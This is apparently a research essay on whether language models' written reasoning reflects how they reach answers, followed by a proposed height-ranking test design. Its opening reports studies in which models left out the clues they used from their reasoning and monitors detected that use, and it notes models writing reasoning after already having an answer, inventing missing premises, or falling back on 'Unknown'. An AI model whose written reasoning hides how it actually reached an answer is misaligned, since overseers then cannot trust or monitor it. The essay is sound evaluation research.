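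METR first measured how well each model could solve each clue without writing out its reasoning. It then examined 21,272 attempts in which the model used a clue that it couldn't solve that way. Only three of them plausibly contained neither a mention of the clue nor the steps for solving it. On simple clues, the models often left out the clue, as in Anthropic's experiment. Even so, another model that read only the problem, the reasoning and the answer detected the use of a clue about 99% of the time, with false alarms on about 4% of attempts without a clue.

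METR's standard for faithfulness was fairly relaxed. A model could pass by showing its calculations, even if it claimed that the numbers came to it in a dream. The standard is still reasonable for judging inference, because a model can work through the steps while being dishonest about where it got the premises.

Difficulty had a similar effect in Boppana, Ma and colleagues' *Reasoning Theater* (2026). They trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their activations partway through the reasoning, and had another model predict the answers from the text alone. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often identify the answer long before the text revealed it. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance for both models. For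 DeepSeek-R1, predictions from the probes and from the text then improved at about the same rate, so the written steps seem to have helped it find the answer.

However, an early answer isn't necessarily a shortcut, because the model may have combined the facts internally and then written out a derivation it no longer needed. Boppana and colleagues' probes can show that the model had its answer before it wrote the derivation, but not whether that answer came from memory or latent reasoning.

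Reasoning on deduction problems may contain fewer unnecessary steps than reasoning on other problems. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), researchers flagged steps that seemed to contribute little and replaced each with text from another problem. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points overall, but by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a test of deduction in which each step depends closely on earlier ones.

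If a model succeeds only when it writes out its reasoning, the writing must have helped, but it may only have given the network more room to compute, as the uninformative numbers did in Greenblatt's two-hop tests. To show that the content mattered, a researcher could change a written intermediate result and check whether the model's conclusion changes to match. Claude 3.5 Haiku passed the same kind of test when researchers substituted California in its internal representations.

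The argument from necessity also doesn't help much with short lists. Choosing B over D takes only two premises, and GPT-6 Astra can follow a chain of ten lookups without writing anything. When such a model writes that B beats C, C beats D, and therefore B beats D, the derivation is valid but is weak evidence of how the model chose B.

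## A test design that combines the controls

If a model could have chosen B without the derivation it wrote, a tester may learn more by changing the premises and checking which answers change. The illustrative design below combines several such changes and is not a reported experiment. All the premises are in the prompt, so it tests how a model uses in-context information. Tests of how a model uses facts learned in training need other controls, such as teaching it invented facts.

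### The basic list

Each prompt ranks seven people by height. A program invents new names for every list and assigns them to places at random. Here, the letters A to G stand for the places from tallest to shortest, but the model never sees these letters. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, switched to random names after finding that the alphabetical order of letters in their early prompts could reveal the ranking.

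The prompt gives the six premises in shuffled order. Half of the premises use "taller" and half use "shorter", so the first name in a premise is equally likely to belong to the taller or the shorter person. The model must then say which of two people is taller, or that it can't tell. Half of the questions name the taller person first.

Only the six interior pairs count towards the main score: BD, BE, BF, CE, CF and DF. The tester also asks about the premise pairs to check that the model can find the relevant statement.

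We would probably learn little about current models from an easier test. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 open models on prompts that stated two relationships among three people or things. On most tasks, the larger models reliably inferred the unstated relationships, even for new names. Some of the tasks were orderings, such as comparisons of age, but with only three people, a model can answer those by tracking just the end items.

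### Making frequency misleading

In the first version of the test, each premise appears five times, making 30 statements. B, C, D, E and F are each the taller person in half of the statements about them, so a model that compares these shares can do no better than chance when choosing between any two of them.

The second version also has 30 statements, but it states the premises from AB to FG 8, 4, 3, 3, 4 and 8 times. It borrows the idea of reversed reward from Jensen and colleagues, who paid monkeys more for correctly choosing lower items. Here the share of statements that a person "wins" by being the taller one rises as the interior people get shorter:

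| Person | Times taller | Times shorter | Share of statements won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.33 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 0.43 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 0.57 |
| F | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| G | 0 | 8 | 0.00 |

A model that picks the person with the higher share gets all six interior pairs wrong. If these shares are used as the direct values, adding value transfer still leaves all six answers wrong for any transfer fraction up to a half.

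Cruder ways of counting do better. A model that compares the number of wins, and guesses when they are equal, would be right 25% of the time. One that prefers whichever name appears more often would be right 50% of the time, because B and F each appear 12 times and C and E each appear 7 times.

An ordered representation can still give the right answers. Suppose a model gives each person a score, fitted so that the taller person in every statement scores 1 higher. The scores 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3 fit every statement exactly, so repeating a statement eight times adds no error. Any method that fits all the premises together therefore puts B two points above D, however often each premise appears. So this control can rule out counting, but it can't distinguish an ordered representation from stepwise derivation.

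A model that has only partly fitted the scores could still fail. Suppose all the scores start at zero, and on each pass through the list every statement corrects 5% of its remaining error. After one pass, each score is proportional to the person's wins minus their losses, which is −4 for B, −1 for C, 0 for D, 1 for E and 4 for F, and all six answers are wrong. The model gets three pairs right after four passes, five after six passes and all six after eleven. A low test score could therefore mean that the model hasn't finished learning the order, rather than that it is counting.

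Comparing scores on the two versions gives a rough estimate of how often a model infers the answer by counting. If it does so on a fraction *p* of the questions and compares win shares on the rest, it should score *p* + ½(1 − *p*) with equal counts and *p* with uneven counts. Scores of 90% and 80%, respectively, would fit a model that counts on four out of five questions.

### When the premises don't settle the question

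The next three versions test whether a model answers when it shouldn't. The simplest deletes every statement that C is taller than D. The remaining premises form two separate lists, A to C and D to G, so they don't determine whether B or E is taller. A model that compares win shares would still choose E, by 0.57 to 0.33. A model that fits the smallest possible scores would also choose E, because it centres each list on zero, which puts B at 0 and E at 0.5. The two models would give different answers for B and F, because F has the higher share but the lower score, −0.5.

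The tester should also ask about D and F in the same prompts. That question still has an answer, so a model that outputs "cannot tell" whenever a list looks incomplete will get it wrong.

The second version uses a relation that isn't transitive, such as "admires". Some relations sound transitive but aren't. For example, a child is a blood relative of both parents, but the parents usually aren't blood relatives of each other.

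Replacing "taller" with "admires" changes the topic as well as the logic, so an invented verb makes a cleaner comparison. Every prompt could say that some people "glim" others, and that nobody glims a person who glims them. Half the prompts would add that if one person glims a second and the second glims a third, the first always glims the third. The other half would say that the first may or may not glim the third. It would follow from the same 30 statements that B glims D in the first half of the prompts, but not in the second.

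The tester should compare these two kinds of prompt with each other, not with the prompts about height, because an unfamiliar word may itself cause mistakes. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) gave four models family-relationship problems in ordinary words and in invented words with explicit definitions. All four did worse with the invented words when they answered without visible reasoning. A reasoning budget often narrowed the gap.

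The third version adds that G is taller than A, which closes the list into a loop. The statements can't all be true, so the model should report a conflict. This test requires a relation that can't form loops, such as height. Cheng and Lippl point out that poker hands form loops in which each hand is more likely than not to beat the next. They found that comparisons between hands outside a loop usually still follow the general order, so a loop of that kind doesn't justify withholding every answer.

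Each premise should appear equally often in this version. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, so they favour neither B nor D. With the uneven counts and the new premise stated eight times, the best-fitting scores would put D 0.65 above B, and the tester couldn't separate the effect of the loop from that of frequency.

### Replacing one premise

The last version returns to height and the uneven counts, but replaces the three statements that C is taller than D with three that G is taller than A. The other 27 statements stay the same. The order is now D, E, F, G, A, B, C. As in the list-linking experiments with monkeys, the right answer to a question about two people can change even though every statement about either of them stays the same.

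Five of the six answers should change. B is now shorter than D, E and F, and C is now shorter than E and F. D is still taller than F.

A model that compares win shares does the opposite. C's share falls to 0 and D's rises to 1, while B, E and F keep the same shares. The model already chose D, E and F over B, and E and F over C, so those five answers don't change. Only its answer for D against F changes, from F to D.

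This model would get every pair wrong in the original list and right in the changed one. A tester who used only the changed list would give it a perfect score for inference, so the useful measure is which answers change between the two lists.

### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that each process works without slips. The first two columns after the explanations give accuracy on the six interior pairs, and the last column shows which of those answers change.

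| Explanation | Equal counts | Uneven counts | CD deleted, B or E? | Relation not transitive | Loop | CD replaced by GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 100% | 100% | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Conflict | All except D and F |
| Comparing win shares | 50% | 0% | E | Higher share | Guess | Only D and F |
| Copying a matching statement, or guessing | 50% | 50% | Guess | Guess | Guess | Random changes |
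| Copying a matching statement, or saying "cannot tell" | 0% | 0% | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | None |
| Comparing fitted scores | 100% | 100% | E | Higher score | Guess | All except D and F |
| Stepwise derivation | 100% | 100% | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Conflict, or the first chain found | All except D and F |

The copying model that outputs "cannot tell" passes two controls without combining any premises, because no statement in those controls names both people in the question. The tester therefore needs answerable questions too.

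The loop is a poor test of whether a model can derive an answer, because a model can validly derive one without detecting that the premises conflict. A model that starts at B needs only two premises, that B is taller than C and that C is taller than D, to conclude that B is taller than D. To detect the conflict, it has to continue through E, F, G and A back to B.

Some combinations of processes would also be hard to separate. For example, a model could fit scores to the people and then check that a chain of premises connects them before answering. It would pass the deletion test, as would a model that derives the answer step by step. Response times, or the amount of reasoning needed at different distances, might help tell the two apart.

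A model that can combine only two premises would get B and D, C and E, and D and F right but guess on the other three pairs. Its accuracy would average 75%, which could look like imperfect reasoning over the whole list unless the tester reports each pair separately.

### Published tests with missing or conflicting premises

The closest published match is ReCogLab, in which Liu and colleagues tested both undetermined pairs and loops. They built their loops by adding a statement to a branching set of age comparisons, because they thought a loop in a single chain would be too easy to spot. In the seven-person loop, for instance, a model could notice, without following the chain, that nobody is always the taller one. A harder version could put a short loop among a larger set of people.

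GPT-4o wrongly accepted 26.7% of the inconsistent sets and wrongly rejected 2.9% of the consistent ones. The much smaller Gemma 2B rejected 93.3% of the consistent sets. A model that rejects almost everything will also reject most inconsistent sets, so its success on them is not evidence that it recognised a conflict.

In the test of undetermined pairs, the models' bias towards "yes" also affected questions that had an answer. When the researchers reversed such a question to make the answer "no", the models were more likely to answer "unknown". Asking which of two people is taller avoids this problem, though a model may still favour the person named first.

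Islam and colleagues tested how 16 open models handle contradictions. Their prompts contained chains of rules, such as "if X then Y", and a starting fact. In the contradiction test, one statement denied something that followed from the first two rules. The models could answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and the researchers counted only "Indeterminate" as correct.

The best of the seven instruction-tuned models gave that answer only 0.3% of the time, but all seven were perfect on chains of 128 rules with no contradiction. The nine reasoning models gave that answer between 7.5% and 72.5% of the time.

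The instruction-tuned models' results on the long chains provide little evidence that they followed the rules, because the correct answer to every question without a contradiction was "True". A model that always answered "True" would score 100% on those questions and zero on the contradictions, which is very close to what these models did. Including some questions whose answer was "False" would have made the test much more informative.

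The comparison with reasoning models is also hard to interpret, because the instruction-tuned models could write at most 128 tokens, while the reasoning models could write up to 6,144 or 8,192. The difference in results may come from the token limits as much as from training.

Other research suggests that more reasoning doesn't always help when a premise is missing. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a question lacked a necessary premise. Their output often identified the missing premise early, but was slow to settle on that judgment and continued with guesses about what the user meant. Models not trained for reasoning gave shorter answers and identified the missing premise quickly. The study tested early reasoning models, so later ones may behave differently.

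Models may also invent the missing premise. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes a maths problem in which a student gains 5 points for each right answer in a contest and loses 2 for each wrong one. When the researchers removed these numbers, a model made up its own and calculated how many problems the student had solved. In the height test, a model could similarly assume that C is taller than D because the rest of the list seems to require it. This assumption might show in its written reasoning but not in its answer alone.

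### Fair instructions

Islam and colleagues also acknowledge that they never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" if the premises conflicted. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" was a defensible answer. Some models may have detected the conflict but used the answer options differently than the researchers intended.

The height test should therefore explain all the options. Every prompt could tell the model that some statements may be repeated, and instruct it to answer "cannot tell" if the statements don't settle the question and "conflict" if they can't all be true. The wording must be the same in every version, because an instruction that appears only with loops would reveal the loop.

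Telling a model that it can withhold an answer may not be enough to make it do so. In an example from *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026), the prompt told a model to answer "insufficient information" if something was missing. Before further training, the model kept trying to solve the problem without identifying what was missing. If a model fails despite clear instructions, the tester can at least rule out a lack of instructions as the cause.

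Clear instructions could also make a model too cautious. *QMFOL* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, at a high reasoning setting, answered "Unknown" to 5.7% of logic questions whose answer was "False". With reasoning off, it was especially likely to answer "Unknown". The researchers think models often fall back on this answer when they can't complete the reasoning.

To correct for this, the tester can subtract the rate of "cannot tell" answers on answerable questions from the rate on unanswerable ones. A model that answers "cannot tell" on 95% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones scores 90 points, while one that always gives that answer scores zero.

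Different models may also respond better to different wordings. Liu and colleagues tried several prompts on 50 practice problems and chose the best for each model before the main test. The height test could do the same with lists that don't appear in the final results. The practice problems should include both answerable and unanswerable questions, since a prompt such as "give your best guess" could improve a model's score on the answerable ones while ruining its score on the unanswerable ones.

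### Immediate answers and written reasoning

The tester should run every version twice, once with immediate answers and once with written reasoning. A strong model would probably pass most of the controls if it could write out the order, so the immediate answers are likely to be more informative about shortcuts. These answers count as immediate only if the developer has really switched off hidden reasoning.

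If a model fails when it must answer immediately but passes when it can write out its reasoning, that would suggest it can combine the premises but needs to write to do it. The opposite result is also possible, since writing out their reasoning led early reasoning models to disregard a missing premise. The tester should keep the two scores separate, since averaging them could hide either pattern.

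### How many trials

Small samples can hide large differences. Jensen and colleagues, for example, had only six first trials per monkey for each new pair. Islam and colleagues ran 20 trials for most conditions and calculated that 19 correct answers out of 20 were compatible with a true accuracy from 76% to 99%.

A reasonable target for the height test is 100 questions for each of the six interior pairs, or 600 per version. A model that guesses between the two names should then have a 95% chance of scoring between about 46% and 54% overall, and between 40% and 60% on any one pair. Each question needs a fresh list in a separate conversation.

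Comparing versions also takes many questions. The tester needs about 200 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% with equal counts to 80% with uneven counts, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 per version.

Each pair needs its own accuracy figure because an average can hide a consistent mistake. A model that always got the pair C and E wrong and the other five right would average 83%. A model with partly fitted scores would make this kind of mistake. Errors spread evenly over the six pairs could give the same average but would suggest a very different explanation.

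### What failure would mean

If a model fails the premise pairs, the tester should try a shorter list or simpler wording before concluding anything about inference.

If a model passes when the counts are equal but falls well below 50% when they are uneven, frequency is affecting its answers. The obvious explanation is that it compares win shares, but partly fitted scores would produce the same result. More reasoning could help separate the two, because further fitting would correct the scores, while a model that kept comparing win shares would stay wrong.

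A model that passes both versions but chooses E over B after the deletion has probably built some kind of order and failed to check whether the premises connect the two people. This is a weakness, because its answer doesn't follow from the remaining premises. But passing both versions is still evidence that the model combined premises when they did connect.

Failing the non-transitive version could mean that the model treats any chain as a ranking, or that it misinterprets the invented verb. The matching transitive prompts help distinguish these explanations. If the model answers "B" in both versions, it is probably ignoring the sentence about what follows. The unfamiliar wording is a more likely cause if the model does badly in both.

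A model could also fail everything because it was trained to answer every question, or to refuse whenever it is unsure. A forced choice between the two names would be a simpler test for the first four rows of failures, but it would only work on questions that have an answer.
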